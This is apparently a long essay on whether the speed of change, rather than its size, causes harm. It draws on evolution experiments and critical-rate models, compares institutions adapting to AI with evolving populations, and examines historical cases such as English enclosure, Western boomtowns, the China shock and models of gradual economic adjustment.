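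The speed of environmental change can stop mattering when enough new individuals join a population. Bell describes a 2008 experiment in which Perron and others treated *Pseudomonas* bacteria with rifampicin while adding bacteria from a population that had never been exposed to the drug. Populations that received few new bacteria survived more often if the dose rose slowly, but those that received many all survived at every speed, presumably because the new bacteria kept the populations large and included resistant types. In 2011 Bell and Gonzalez grew yeast in rows of wells with increasing amounts of salt. When they moved 5 per cent of the yeast between wells in each growth cycle, populations at the salty edge adapted and survived about twice as often as isolated ones.

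Yeast that had lived in gradually worsening conditions also survived a later jump to lethal salt more often. In another experiment, eight growth cycles in moderately salty conditions helped baker's yeast survive a lethal concentration but did not help a closely related wild species. Algae that had adapted to one harsh environment were more likely than unstressed algae to die out when exposed to a different kind of stress. Earlier exposure seems to help mainly when the later change is of the same kind.

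Farms and forests provide unplanned examples. Powdery mildew, a fungus that attacks cereals, produces enormous numbers of spores and evolved resistance to one new class of fungicide within two years. In field trials, the share of resistant fungus rose from 2 to 58 per cent after three treatments. Chestnut trees disappeared throughout their range after people introduced a foreign fungus, and they showed almost no sign of evolving resistance. Bell attributes such failures in trees to their very long generations.

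### Rates of change in the wild

Simulations by Pagel and colleagues suggested that evolution can follow a moving optimum at only about 2 to 4 per cent of a trait's standard deviation per generation. For comparison with real animals, they examined records of 37 populations, nearly all of them birds, which researchers had followed for a median of 29 years. The records covered the timing of seasonal events, such as arrival or egg-laying. In 25 populations these events were happening earlier, at a median rate of 2.2 per cent of a standard deviation a year. If a generation lasts two to four years, that is 4.4 to 8.8 per cent per generation, which is above the range in the simulations.

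Pagel and colleagues calculated a critical rate for each simulated population that survived to the end. The birds' rates of change were higher than 68 to 86 per cent of these critical rates. But bird populations with longer records changed more slowly, and this trend points to a long-term rate of 2 to 4 per cent per generation for most birds, in line with the simulations.

This agreement supports a speed limit less strongly than it appears to. The simulations leave out plasticity, which field researchers think can explain the earlier laying of the great tits in Wytham Woods, so the birds' rates of change may not show how fast they can evolve. The records also contain no comparison between fast and slow versions of the same warming, and populations that died out early are unlikely to have left long records.

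Artificial selection shows that genes can sometimes support much faster change. In one laboratory, the average number of bristles on fruit flies' abdomens rose by 18 to 22 per cent of a standard deviation per generation for 75 to 90 generations. But in experiments of this kind, researchers typically exclude 80 to 95 per cent of each generation from breeding and then restore the population to its original size. Few wild populations could withstand such losses. The fly experiments do not contradict the limit of 2 to 4 per cent, because that limit applies to change that a population can survive unaided.

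Plants offer some direct evidence that adaptation can be too slow. Bell cites a review of 35 studies of wild plants, all of which found some adaptive response to climate change. Twelve of the studies compared the speed of adaptation with the speed of environmental change, and eight of those concluded that the plants were not adapting fast enough.

### When slower change is worse

Guzella, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *Slower environmental change hinders adaptation from standing genetic variation*, obtained the opposite result with *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a tiny worm. They moved four populations straight from a salt concentration of 25 millimolar to one of 305 millimolar. For seven others, they raised the concentration by 8 millimolar per generation until it reached the same level after 35 generations. The worms fertilised themselves, so they could not combine genes from different families,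 and the experiment was too short for new mutations to matter much, so adaptation had to come from genetic types present at the start.

Two of those types, L28 and L11, explain most of what happened. L28 did best in high salt, L11 did better in low salt, and they were equally successful at about 225 millimolar. Under sudden change, selection favoured L28 from the first generation, and it had almost taken over by the fiftieth. Under gradual change, the salt took about 25 generations to reach 225 millimolar. Until then L11 had the advantage and L28 remained rare, even though the population would later need it.

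A rare type can disappear by chance. To see whether L28 had done so, Guzella and colleagues took worms from the seven gradual populations at generation 35 and kept their descendants in high salt for another 30 generations. L28 spread in all the descendant populations of one of the seven, in some of those of three others, and in none of those of the remaining three. Freezing and thawing the worms in between may also have removed L28 from some populations, so slow change may not have caused every loss.

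The researchers kept the populations at a set size, so the experiment measured adaptation, not extinction. New mutations or sexual reproduction might also have recreated what a population had lost. Still, the worms' early successes led away from the best type for high salt, whereas the early mutations in *E. coli* were steps towards strong resistance. Gradual change helps if whatever succeeds in the intermediate conditions is also useful at the end.

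*Evolutionary Adaptation in Heterogeneous and Changing Environments* (Chaturvedi and Chatterjee, 2025) describes a computer model in which slower change can even cause extinction. The simulated organisms alternate between two environments, only one of which changes. A plant, for example, might face summers that grow hotter every year and winters that stay the same. At first, the best strategy is a compromise between the two seasons, and it shifts as the summers warm. Once the seasons differ too much, no compromise works well, and the best strategy abruptly becomes specialising in one of them.

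If the best strategy jumps back to winter, a population that has been adapting to hotter summers is suddenly far from the new optimum. Slow warming gives it more generations to move away from the winter optimum, so the jump is more likely to wipe it out. Under faster warming, the jump comes sooner, while the population is still close enough to the winter optimum to recover. Populations therefore die out if the change is slower than some minimum speed.

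The model produces a minimum speed only under rather special conditions. Unsuitable traits must be more harmful in the changing environment than in the stable one, and the organisms must encounter the stable environment only slightly more often than the critical frequency at which specialising in it becomes the best long-term strategy. When they encounter it less often, the model produces the familiar maximum speed instead. So far, researchers have found the minimum speed only in a simulation, not in a living population.

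Interrupting a change can also do harm. Bell mentions an experiment in which researchers gradually raised the temperature of viruses that infect bacteria. Fewer populations survived when the researchers periodically returned them to their original temperature, probably because heat-resistant types lost their advantage during each break.

### What laboratory populations can establish about rate

A controlled experiment can show that the speed of a change caused extinctions, because the populations start out alike and the researchers assign each one a speed. But they can't vary speed alone. If the size of the change is fixed, a slower change lasts longer and gives the population more generations in which mutations can appear, while if the duration is fixed, a faster change ends in harsher conditions. Lindsey and colleagues fixed the size, so someone could object that the populations they exposed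 to gradual change benefited from the extra time rather than the lower speed.

A change of a given size can be slowed only by spreading it over more time, so slowing the change and allowing more time for it are the same thing. The engineered mutants also show that it matters when the extra time comes. The first mutation was able to spread during the time at intermediate doses, but could not have spread in the same amount of time at the final dose.

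Whether the survivors evolved is less certain. When researchers moved algae directly into salty water, lines that had evolved in salt survived at up to 20 grams per litre, while their ancestors failed at much lower concentrations. But ancestors that had first spent time in mildly salty water also survived at 20 grams, and evolved lines given the same preparation survived at about 40. Gradual exposure therefore helped partly because the algae adjusted without changing genetically. Bell recommends sequencing or crossing the survivors to check for genetic change, and considers the evidence for it conclusive in the experiment by Lindsey and colleagues.

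The choice of organism also limits the conclusions. Even the small populations in the streptomycin experiment had at least 400 million cells, so new mutations were plentiful. Large animals and plants have far smaller populations and must rely mainly on variation they already possess, as the worms did. Bell listed as one of the field's firm conclusions that abrupt stress makes survival less likely than gradual stress does, but he wrote this a year before the worm results appeared. He thought the most serious gap was the lack of field experiments, and proposed exposing whole communities of predators and prey to the same stress in large arrays of tanks, midway in scale between a laboratory well and a small lake.

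## Do institutions resemble evolving populations?

Although an examining board has no genes or offspring, it has a stock of rules, can replace them only so fast, and can absorb only so much damage while they don't fit its circumstances. In birds, similar features produce a critical rate. The formula for that rate may also apply to institutions, if each of its terms has a counterpart that behaves in the same way.

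### The terms of the formula

| Term | In a population of birds | Nearest counterpart in an institution |
|---|---|---|
| *r*ₘₐₓ | Yearly growth when the birds are well adapted | Yearly surplus of money and staff when the rules fit |
| *T* | Time between generations | Time between chances to change a rule, such as a legislative or budget cycle |
| *h*²*σ*² | Inherited variation in laying date | Variety of rules in use, so far as people keep and copy the successful ones |
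| *γ* | Strength of selection | Strength of feedback from failure |
| *B* | Shift in the best laying date per degree of warming | Change in the rules that a given rise in AI capability requires |
| *b* | Adjustment by individual birds | Discretion under existing rules |

Spare resources correspond to *r*ₘₐₓ only if they renew themselves. A school with a large reserve fund can pay for resits and extra invigilators through several years of mismatch, but once it has spent the fund, it is no better off than a school that never had one. If the change continues indefinitely, only the school's yearly surplus matters.

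Generation time is harder to match because an institution changes on several cycles at once. In *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance*, the economic historian Douglass North (1990) describes formal rules as a hierarchy in which each level is harder to change than the one below it. A teacher can change an assignment overnight, while a new education act may take years. Habits and customs change at yet another speed. North observes that revolutionaries can replace all the formal rules while old habits persist, and that the eventual result is usually much less revolutionary than the new rules.

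*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) explains that legislators can change laws quickly because other rules set out how to change them, whereas unwritten norms usually change slowly. But habits sometimes change faster than laws. Smoking in public places, for example, became unacceptable well before comprehensive bans. The value of *T* therefore depends on which rules or habits have to change.

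The closest institutional equivalent to genetic variance is what North calls adaptive efficiency, a society's ability to keep solving new problems over time. He argues that since nobody knows the right solutions in advance, the society that allows the most trials is the most likely to find them. It must also learn from failures and close down organisations that don't work, including political ones. Twenty examining boards with twenty policies on chatbots provide variety, but that variety is useless if nobody compares the results. Variety also causes a problem for examining boards that it doesn't cause for birds, because universities need grades from different boards to be comparable.

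Feedback from failure fits the formula least well. For birds, *γ* measures both the harm a mismatch does and the pressure to adapt, because the birds that suffer the harm leave fewer offspring. In institutions, severe harm can produce little pressure to adapt. Spain fell from the most powerful country in the Western world to a second-rate power during the seventeenth century, and many Spaniards saw it happening. In 1623 a reform committee recommended measures to the king ranging from founding a bank to limiting the number of servants. North quotes a historian as saying that the reformers reputedly achieved only the abolition of the ruff collar.

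Let *γ* stand for the harm alone, and let *φ* be the strength of the feedback. The formula then becomes

critical rate = *φ* × √(2 *r*ₘₐₓ / (*γT*)) × *h*²*σ*² / |*B* − *b*|

If harm and feedback both quadruple, the critical rate doubles, as it does for birds, but if only the harm quadruples, the rate halves. Greater harm from a mismatch therefore helps an institution keep up only if the people who can change the rules feel that harm.

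### A flexible rule and a fixed one

Negligence law is an example of a high value of *b*. It requires people to take reasonable care, and courts decide what that means in each new situation. In 1916 New York's highest court heard the case of Donald MacPherson, who was thrown from his Buick when a defective wooden wheel collapsed. He had bought the car from a dealer, and manufacturers generally owed a duty of care only to their direct customers, except for inherently dangerous products such as poisons. The court decided that a badly made car was dangerous enough to fall under this exception, and held Buick liable without needing a new statute.

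California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, is closer to the other extreme. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its frontier models had mostly been trained with no more than that, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A company that has trained even one model above the threshold remains subject to the law, but the definition now misses some of the most capable models. The law provides for a yearly review of the definition, which should help officials notice the problem, but fixing it requires new legislation.

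If existing law can absorb nine-tenths of the required adjustment, the formula gives a critical rate ten times as high as for a rule that can absorb none. But the flexible rule has its own delays. The court decided MacPherson's case almost six years after the accident, and could not have decided it until someone had been hurt and had filed a suit. A developer can check a numerical threshold before training begins, but may not learn what reasonable care means until a judge rules on it.

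This flexibility also has limits. A negligence claim needs a defendant, and Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, there may be nobody to sue. They suggest borrowing from maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is out of reach. A court could seize an AI agent's funds or "arrest" its software in the same way. The idea is centuries old, but applying it to software would probably require a new rule, just as a bird population needs genetic change once its members can't adjust any further.

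The biological formula has separate terms for individual adjustment and evolution. The two are hard to separate in MacPherson's case, because the court both applied the existing law and changed it for later cases. The same difficulty arises in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), by the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, where a firm's routines play roughly the part of genes. Their firms deliberately search for better routines and keep what they learn, so the changes a firm makes during its lifetime are also inherited. Evolutionary ideas can still describe such firms, but nobody can assign values to *b* and *h*²*σ*² independently.

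### When reorganising is itself dangerous

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman took the ecological comparison furthest. According to AcaWiki's *The population ecology of organizations*, they argued in their 1977 article against the usual focus on adaptation and treated organisations as largely inert, so that an industry changes mainly because new organisations replace old ones. In 1984 they defined an organisation as structurally inert if it reorganises much more slowly than its environment changes. An agency that needs five years to reorganise is therefore inert if its field is transformed every two years, but not if that happens every thirty.

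They thought inertia was partly a by-product of stable procedures, which organisations need in order to produce consistent results and account for their decisions. People prefer to deal with organisations that do both. An examining board that rewrote its regulations every month might keep up with chatbots, but universities could not interpret its grades.

Reorganising can also be risky in itself. In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited I*, Hannan, Polos and Carroll (2002) derived that an organisation becomes more likely to die the longer it spends reorganising. The basic model of bird evolution does not include this risk. If a reorganisation takes three years and AI makes a new one necessary every two, the organisation is always reorganising and its risk of dying stays high. It might fail even though each reorganisation was sensible on its own.

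*Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited III* concludes that natural selection favours organisations that resist changes to their basic structure, and does so more strongly when the consequences of such changes are harder to foresee. Old institutions may therefore be especially hard to change, having survived partly by avoiding risky reorganisations. Both results are theorems about formal models, so their relevance to a particular court or ministry depends on how well the models' assumptions fit it.

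### A speed limit without genes

An older argument leads to a critical rate without relying on inheritance or death. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) studied regulators, meaning anything that keeps important quantities within acceptable limits despite disturbances. Examples are a thermostat and a cyclist keeping a bicycle upright.

Suppose a regulator faces nine different disturbances and has three possible responses, and that under any single response the nine disturbances would lead to nine different outcomes. However the regulator chooses, there will be at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes, so it cannot produce the same desired outcome every time. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety: a regulator can reduce the variety of outcomes only by increasing the variety of its responses.

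He also showed that a regulator's capacity to receive and pass on information limits how much it can do, and how fast. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, and the manoeuvres of each can produce a million bits of information a day. The general's ten signallers can together transmit 576,000 bits a day, about 6 per cent of the total. Even with better judgement, he could not counter every manoeuvre, because he doesn't hear about most of them in time.

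A regulator of AI could be in a similar position. If an agency can evaluate 40 AI systems a year, its critical rate is 40 releases a year. It keeps up if developers release 35 a year, but if they release 50, its backlog grows by ten every year, even though the agency is working as well as before.

This holds only if each system needs separate treatment. One general rule, such as making developers pay for any harm, may cover hundreds of systems without hundreds of evaluations. A regulator can also rely on passive protection. Ashby contrasted the fencer, who must watch and parry every thrust, with the tortoise, whose shell makes many kinds of blow nearly harmless. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a later account of his theory, adds a term for such buffering, which reduces the variety that active responses have to match. A school can protect itself in this way by counting the home essay for only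 a twentieth of the final grade.

### Where the comparison fails

In the basic model, a bird population always lags behind a moving optimum because it begins to evolve only after the environment has changed. A school can read about next year's chatbots and change its examination before they arrive, so in principle it need not lag at all. But its forecast may be wrong, and a school that prepares carefully for the wrong technology could end up further from what it needs than one that waited. People who see a problem may also be unable to act on it, as the case of Spain's reformers shows.

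Institutions can copy one another's regulations as soon as they read them, whereas a successful gene variant takes generations to spread through a bird population. But copying can reduce the variety that makes it possible to discover better rules. AcaWiki contrasts Hannan and Freeman's approach with that of Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, who sought in 1983 to explain why organisations are so similar. Part of their answer was that organisations imitate each other when uncertain what to do. If every institution copies the same untested policy, any flaw in it affects them all.

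In the bird model, the speed at which spring temperatures change is fixed from outside, but people can slow the technological change they have to adapt to. Kaplan describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures. Each company would stay below a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. The speed of technological change would then depend partly on the progress of adaptation.

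Public institutions also seldom die. North wrote his book partly to explain why economies that perform badly can survive for so long, and he describes three centuries of relative stagnation in Spain. A school whose grades no longer mean anything may go on issuing them. Researchers therefore can't define failure as extinction and need another definition, such as universities no longer trusting the grades. An institution that has failed this way may still recover, because it keeps its buildings, staff and legal powers. This persistence also weakens selection, because a failing institution that never closes leaves no room for a better one.

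Jahn and colleagues could lose every line of bacteria on their faster antibiotic schedules without losing the species, but there is only one world society. No other world met AI more slowly, and no neighbouring society could replace this one if it failed. Countries have different laws, so they have some chance to learn from one another. But many of them face the same AI systems at about the same time, and a disaster that crossed borders could harm careful countries too.

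### No unit for a critical rate

Biologists can state the critical rate for great tits in degrees a year, but AI capability has no equivalent unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that existing measures can usually show which of two AI systems is better, but not by how much. Similarly, a person who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test isn't necessarily 50 per cent better at mathematics than one who scores 4.

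This makes it uncertain even whether progress is steady. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many tests into a single index, on which the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, in what looks like a straight line. METR measures how long human experts take to do tasks that AI can complete about half the time, and this "time horizon" has grown exponentially. Lewis thinks the two graphs show essentially the same trend on different scales. He notes that if capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all previous progress combined.

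In the moving-optimum model, a population's lag behind the optimum levels off if the optimum moves steadily, but not if it keeps accelerating. The model's prediction for institutions may therefore depend on the scale used to measure AI progress. Someone using Epoch's index might predict that institutions will settle at a fixed distance behind, while someone using time horizons would predict that they will eventually fail.

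Pretraining loss doesn't solve the problem. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list several difficulties that Pachocki himself acknowledged, including that companies' figures are hard to compare and that nobody knows how low the loss can go. They add that developers could game the measure. For instance, it should be possible to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text worse than its abilities suggest.

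A more promising approach is to measure what AI demands of a particular institution in units the institution already uses. The imaginary agency can complete 40 evaluations a year, and a court can decide only so many cases. Measuring these limits doesn't require a scale of AI capability. The limits would not add up to a critical rate for society, because institutions do different work and can sometimes take over from one another. They also don't convert into a safe speed for AI progress, because a small advance in capability may generate far more new cases than a large one.

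The biological numbers therefore don't apply to institutions, but institutions could still have a critical rate of change. This requires only that an institution has a maximum speed of adjustment, that it keeps needing to adjust faster than that, and that the resulting mismatch eventually stops it from doing its job. An institution can avoid the limit if general rules can handle most of the change, if it prepares in time, or if people slow the change down.

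## Has rapid change by itself damaged societies before?

Many societies have suffered during rapid change, but it is hard to show that speed caused the harm, because fast changes are often large as well. A fair test would compare places that went through equally large changes at different speeds, as the antibiotic experiments did with bacteria, but nobody can assign speeds to societies. Governments sometimes influence the pace, and those that can slow a change may also be better at helping the people it harms. The timing of measurement also matters, because damage that will fade in five years can at first look the same as damage that will last a generation.

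### The English enclosures

The best-known argument that speed matters is Polanyi's (1944) account of the enclosure of English farmland in *The Great Transformation*. In the Tudor and early Stuart period, landlords hedged off fields and commons that villagers had shared, and often turned ploughed land into sheep pasture. Polanyi accepted that this was economic progress, because enclosed land was worth two or three times as much as open land and the wool supplied a growing cloth industry. But pasture employed fewer people than ploughed land, and landlords pulled down the houses of families they no longer needed.

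Polanyi held that the rate of a change is "often of no less importance than the direction of the change itself". Whether families evicted by enclosure suffered lasting harm depended on how quickly they found other work, such as spinning and weaving, compared with how quickly they lost the land. From the 1490s to the 1640s, the Crown passed laws against enclosure and prosecuted landlords. Polanyi believed that England escaped grave damage only because these efforts slowed enclosure to a bearable pace.

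To test this claim about a critical rate, Polanyi would have needed to compare England with a similar country that had the same enclosures but no royal interference. He had no such case. He also conceded that the laws against enclosure never seem to have seriously obstructed it. Landlords had their own servants sworn in as jurors, and some avoided a penalty by ploughing a single furrow across a pasture. He replied that a law can slow a trend without stopping it, which is true in general, but he gave no figures to show that these laws slowed enclosure.

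In 1983, J. R. Wordie estimated that landowners had already enclosed about 45 per cent of England by 1500, then added only about 2 per cent in the sixteenth century and about 24 per cent in the seventeenth. The slow pace of the sixteenth century fits Polanyi's account, but England's growing population and rising grain prices may also explain it, because they gave landlords less reason to replace crops with sheep. The faster enclosure of the seventeenth century doesn't settle the matter either, because it was also milder. As Polanyi noted, landlords by then more often intended to plough the land they enclosed, which preserved jobs.

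In his foreword to a later edition of Polanyi's book, the economist Joseph Stiglitz draws a parallel with Russia in the 1990s. Russia moved rapidly from central planning to markets. Its economy shrank by almost half, and the share of people living on less than four dollars a day rose from 2 to nearly 50 per cent. But Poland also freed most of its prices and opened up to trade almost at once, in 1990, and its economy was growing again by 1992, so speed alone cannot explain Russia's collapse. Stiglitz also blames the order of the reforms, because Russia introduced markets before it had the laws and institutions they need.

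### Boomtowns of the American West

In the 1970s, energy companies opened mines, oil fields and power stations in thinly populated parts of the western United States, and some small towns grew extremely fast. In a 1976 article in *Science*, John Gilmore suggested that population growth of about 10 per cent a year strains a town's services, and that growth above 15 per cent seems to cause local institutions to break down. Other estimates from the period suggested that problems began at between 5 and 10 per cent.

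A town of 5,000 that grows by 5 per cent a year reaches 10,000 in about 14 years. At 15 per cent, it takes five. Both towns eventually need the same number of houses, teachers and sewers, but the faster-growing one has to provide them almost three times as fast, often before a new mine has paid much tax. Gilmore described a cycle in which poor housing and services drive workers away, high turnover makes the mine less productive, and the town then has less money to improve its services.

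The limit probably varies by place. The US Department of Energy (1978) attributed boomtown problems to a mismatch between the number of new jobs and a region's capacity to absorb them. Its example was Sweetwater County, Wyoming, where energy development created 8,000 jobs. A large city could have absorbed that many without much difficulty.

Kenneth Wilkinson and three colleagues reviewed the research in 1982 and found that much of the evidence for social breakdown in boomtowns was poor. Researchers often lacked measurements from before the boom, or relied on claims that earlier writers had never documented. A rise in arrests, for instance, may only mean that a town has more people, particularly young men.

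Better evidence came in 2001, when Michael Smith, Richard Krannich and Lori Hunter published a study of four rural communities in Utah and Wyoming, three of which had gone through a boom. The study used surveys from several points over about two decades. Residents' well-being fell during the booms, which supports the idea that rapid growth does harm, but it largely recovered afterwards.

It is hard to tell from these towns whether the speed of growth or its total size caused the damage, because the towns that grew faster also grew more. After five years, a town growing by 15 per cent a year has doubled, while one growing by 3 per cent a year is 16 per cent larger. The towns also recovered after the rapid growth had ended. A town may be able to repair the damage from a few years of 15 per cent growth but not keep up with such growth indefinitely, just as an animal population can recover from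 a sudden change more easily than it can cope with one that never stops.

### Does economic growth destabilise governments?

*Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (Olson, 1963) argued that rapid economic growth could make poor countries politically unstable. Around 1960, many American officials and scholars believed that growth would make these countries more stable. The American Interest (2006) describes the article as widely read and much criticised, and says it took courage to write when American ambitions for foreign aid were at their peak.

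Olson argued that fast growth creates many losers as well as winners and weakens both groups' ties to the existing order. Suppose ten villagers each earn 100 coins a year. A new mill raises one villager's income to 300 and lowers everyone else's to 90. Average income rises from 100 to 111, but nine of the ten villagers are poorer. The winner may also resent having new wealth without matching political influence.

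Olson expected rapid decline to be destabilising too. He acknowledged that even if every period of rapid growth had been unstable, this would not prove his hypothesis, since the instability might have had other causes. Russia, for example, industrialised quickly before the revolutions of 1917, but it also lost a war with Japan and entered the First World War.

The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968) that traditional and modern societies both tend to be stable, but that moving from one to the other is dangerous. Education, cities and mass media draw new groups into politics. If this happens faster than parties, legislatures and government departments develop, people make demands that no institution can handle, and riots or coups may follow.

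Statistical studies have mostly found the opposite of Olson's prediction about growth. In *What Makes Democracies Endure?* (1996), Adam Przeworski and three colleagues examined 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. Democracies were more likely to survive when their economies were growing, including when growth exceeded 5 per cent a year, and much less likely to survive when incomes fell.

A fall in growth may be a result of political trouble as well as a cause. To separate the two, Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti used rainfall data from 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999, because drought harms farming economies but is not caused by civil war. They estimated in 2004 that a five-percentage-point drop in growth raised the likelihood of civil conflict in the following year by about half. Antonio Ciccone disputed this in 2011, arguing that the result depended on how they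 had measured changes in rainfall.

Olson was therefore probably right about rapid decline and wrong about rapid growth, at least as a general rule. The studies are a weaker test of Huntington's argument, which concerns the gap between how fast people enter politics and how fast institutions develop. Yearly changes in national income measure neither. An economy can also grow by 6 per cent a year because people are doing more of the same work, with little change in how they live.

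### A speed limit for firms

In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), the economist Edith Penrose argued that an organisation might have a maximum rate of growth but no maximum size, because expansion depends on managers who know the firm and are used to working together. New hires can't bring that experience with them, and the existing managers have to train them while also running the business.

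Suppose that each experienced manager can train one newcomer every four years without neglecting other work. A firm with 100 managers can then have at most 125 after a year. Whatever its size, a firm can grow by no more than 25 per cent a year, but there is no limit on how large it can eventually become. In ecological terms, the limit on growth is soft, because a firm can hire faster than this, but some of its managers will then not know how to do their jobs.

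Some economists have tested whether speed itself does harm by checking whether firms that grow unusually fast in one period grow more slowly in the next. They often do, but a temporary surge in demand would produce the same pattern. Freek Vermeulen and Harry Barkema came closer to a fair test in 2002 by comparing expansions of similar size at different speeds. They followed 22 Dutch companies for more than two decades and found that foreign subsidiaries contributed less to profits when a company had set them up in quick succession. However, the companies chose their own pace, and those that expanded quickly may have chosen worse opportunities. The result also suggests only that rapid expansion lowers profits, and doesn't show how fast a company would have to expand before it collapsed.

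### Factory towns and Chinese imports

China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 3.1 per cent in 1991 to 17.6 per cent in 2015. Many economists had expected the effect on workers in rich countries to be mild, because people who lost factory jobs could move to other industries or regions. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, compared American local labour markets that faced more Chinese competition with those that faced less. They followed these markets until 2019 to see whether employment recovered after the competition stopped intensifying around 2010.

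Places hit by import competition had not recovered by 2019. The competition had lowered the share of working-age people with factory jobs by an estimated 1.54 percentage points, and 86 per cent of that loss appeared as a fall in total employment. Few people moved away, and government payments replaced only a small part of the lost income. Places with few college graduates, or with many jobs in a narrow range of industries, did worst.

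Autor and his co-authors think the speed made things worse. Because so many jobs disappeared from the same towns in a short time, people were looking for work in the middle of a local recession. Earlier researchers had found that workers who lose their jobs in a recession lose more earnings over the long term than those who lose them in better times. That finding is some of the best evidence that losing many jobs at once does more harm per worker, although recessions also differ from normal times in other ways.

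Autor and colleagues also examined two other shocks, one slower and one much faster.

| Shock | When it grew worse | Employment in the places hit hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Decline of coal mining | 1980–2000 | Still lower in 2006; later estimates are imprecise |
| Chinese import competition | About 1992–2010 | Still lower in 2019 |
| Great Recession | 2006–2009 | About half of the initial effect remained in 2019 |

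The recession, the loss of factory jobs to China and the decline of coal all had effects that lasted long after the shock itself, even though the recession was the fastest of the three and coal's decline the slowest. This is some evidence against speed as the main cause of lasting harm, but the comparison cannot isolate speed, because the shocks differed in size and type. Only about a third of local labour markets had any coal jobs in 1980. Many jobs lost in the recession came back when demand recovered, but most factory jobs lost to China did not. Coal's decline does show that job losses spread over twenty years can still do lasting damage.

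*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) followed individual workers from 2000 to 2019. It found that after 2010, the places that had faced the most competition gained more jobs than they had lost. Most of the new jobs were in services such as shops, restaurants, schools and health care, and many paid poorly. They went largely to young adults and to immigrants taking their first American job.

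This is consistent with the earlier finding that employment stayed low. The number of jobs rose relative to the 2000 population, but the population also grew, partly because fewer people left, so the share of people with jobs remained lower than elsewhere.

Most of the original factory workers did not share in the recovery. One standard deviation more local exposure to imports made them about 1 percentage point less likely to be employed by 2010. That gap had mostly closed by 2019, but they were still less likely to have well-paid jobs and had not fully recovered their lost earnings. They had also become less likely to work in another part of the country.

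The towns thus adjusted more through newcomers than through changes in existing residents. This suggests one way speed could matter. If a factory town loses its industry over forty years, most of its workers can retire from the jobs they trained for while their children train for something else. If the loss takes only ten years, many workers have to change occupation in middle age.

Workers do seem to cope better with some slower changes. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, a study of careers in Sweden, reports that workers in declining occupations avoided most of the potential damage on average. Those who had earned the least in their occupation lost more, up to 8 to 11 per cent of their earnings. Sweden also offers more retraining and support than the United States, so the milder losses may have little to do with speed.

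### The economic case for gradual change

Because there are few fair historical tests, economists have built models in which they can vary the speed of a change while keeping its final size fixed. The basic argument for gradual change is that fewer people are still in the affected jobs when the worst effects arrive.

Suppose a new machine eventually lowers pay in a trade by a fraction *d*, and that a fraction *α* of the trade's workers leave each year, either for other work at their old pay or into retirement. If pay falls all at once, the average worker loses *d*/*α* years' worth of former pay. If it falls evenly over *D* years, the average loss is

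*d*(1 − e^(−*αD*)) / (*α*²*D*)

The table shows the average loss, in years of former pay, when pay falls by 30 per cent.

| Workers leaving each year | Pay falls at once | Pay falls over 20 years | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 6.0 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 20 per cent | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

Gradual change therefore prevents more losses when workers are slow to leave. But these figures cover only the people who lose. Everyone else has to wait longer for the cheaper goods that the machine makes possible, so anyone arguing for slowing down has to show that protecting those who lose justifies the delay.

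*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) models workers as spread over "islands", each representing a type of job. A new technology or foreign producer begins to supply what some islands make, at a cost that falls over time, and wages on those islands fall with it. Workers move to unaffected islands at a limited rate, and wages elsewhere rise. Everyone benefits in the long run, but people on the affected islands can lose a great deal first.

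Lehr and Restrepo estimated from American workers' earnings losses that, apart from retirement, only 2.7 per cent of affected workers a year left routine jobs that machines could do, and only 1.8 per cent left work that competed with Chinese imports. At 2.7 per cent a year, half would still be in the affected jobs after about 26 years. Bocquet (2025) estimates, in a model of France, that the workforce takes around ten years to rearrange itself after firms adopt robots, and that this delay reduces the benefits of the robots by about 40 per cent.

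Lehr and Restrepo found that a temporary tax on the new technology would be worthwhile. For the automation of routine jobs, the best tax started at about 7 to 16 per cent, depending on how easily households could borrow and share risks, and then declined. Without the tax, automation made affected workers 1 to 3 per cent worse off over their lifetimes and other workers about 8 per cent better off. The tax raised the affected workers' welfare by 2 to 4 percentage points and reduced the others' gain by 1 to 2 points.

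When Lehr and Restrepo instead made the technology advance at half the speed towards the same final level, without any tax, overall welfare fell by 0.42 per cent in the case of automation and by 0.05 per cent in the case of Chinese imports. Slower progress protects wages, as a tax does, but society gives up some cheaper production without gaining revenue that the government can distribute. Once the best taxes were in place, faster progress always increased welfare in their model.

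This is close to a fair test of speed, and it counts against slowing technology itself. However, the model measures harm only by what people can afford to consume. Research has also linked Chinese imports to more deaths from drugs and alcohol, more child poverty and more political extremism. If faster change makes those effects worse, the model underestimates the benefits of slower change.

Lehr and Restrepo also apply this method to Colombia's trade reform, whose pace the government did control. Between 1990 and 1992, Colombia reduced its effective tariffs on manufactured imports from about 75 to 25 per cent. They calculate that about a quarter of the protection it removed should still have been in place in 2000. Such a sudden reform would have been best only if about 20 per cent of affected workers had changed jobs each year, and the actual figure was nearer 3 per cent. But the government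 had originally planned a gradual reform. It moved quickly because it feared that firms would not take a slow one seriously and that opponents would have time to stop it, and the model leaves out both risks.

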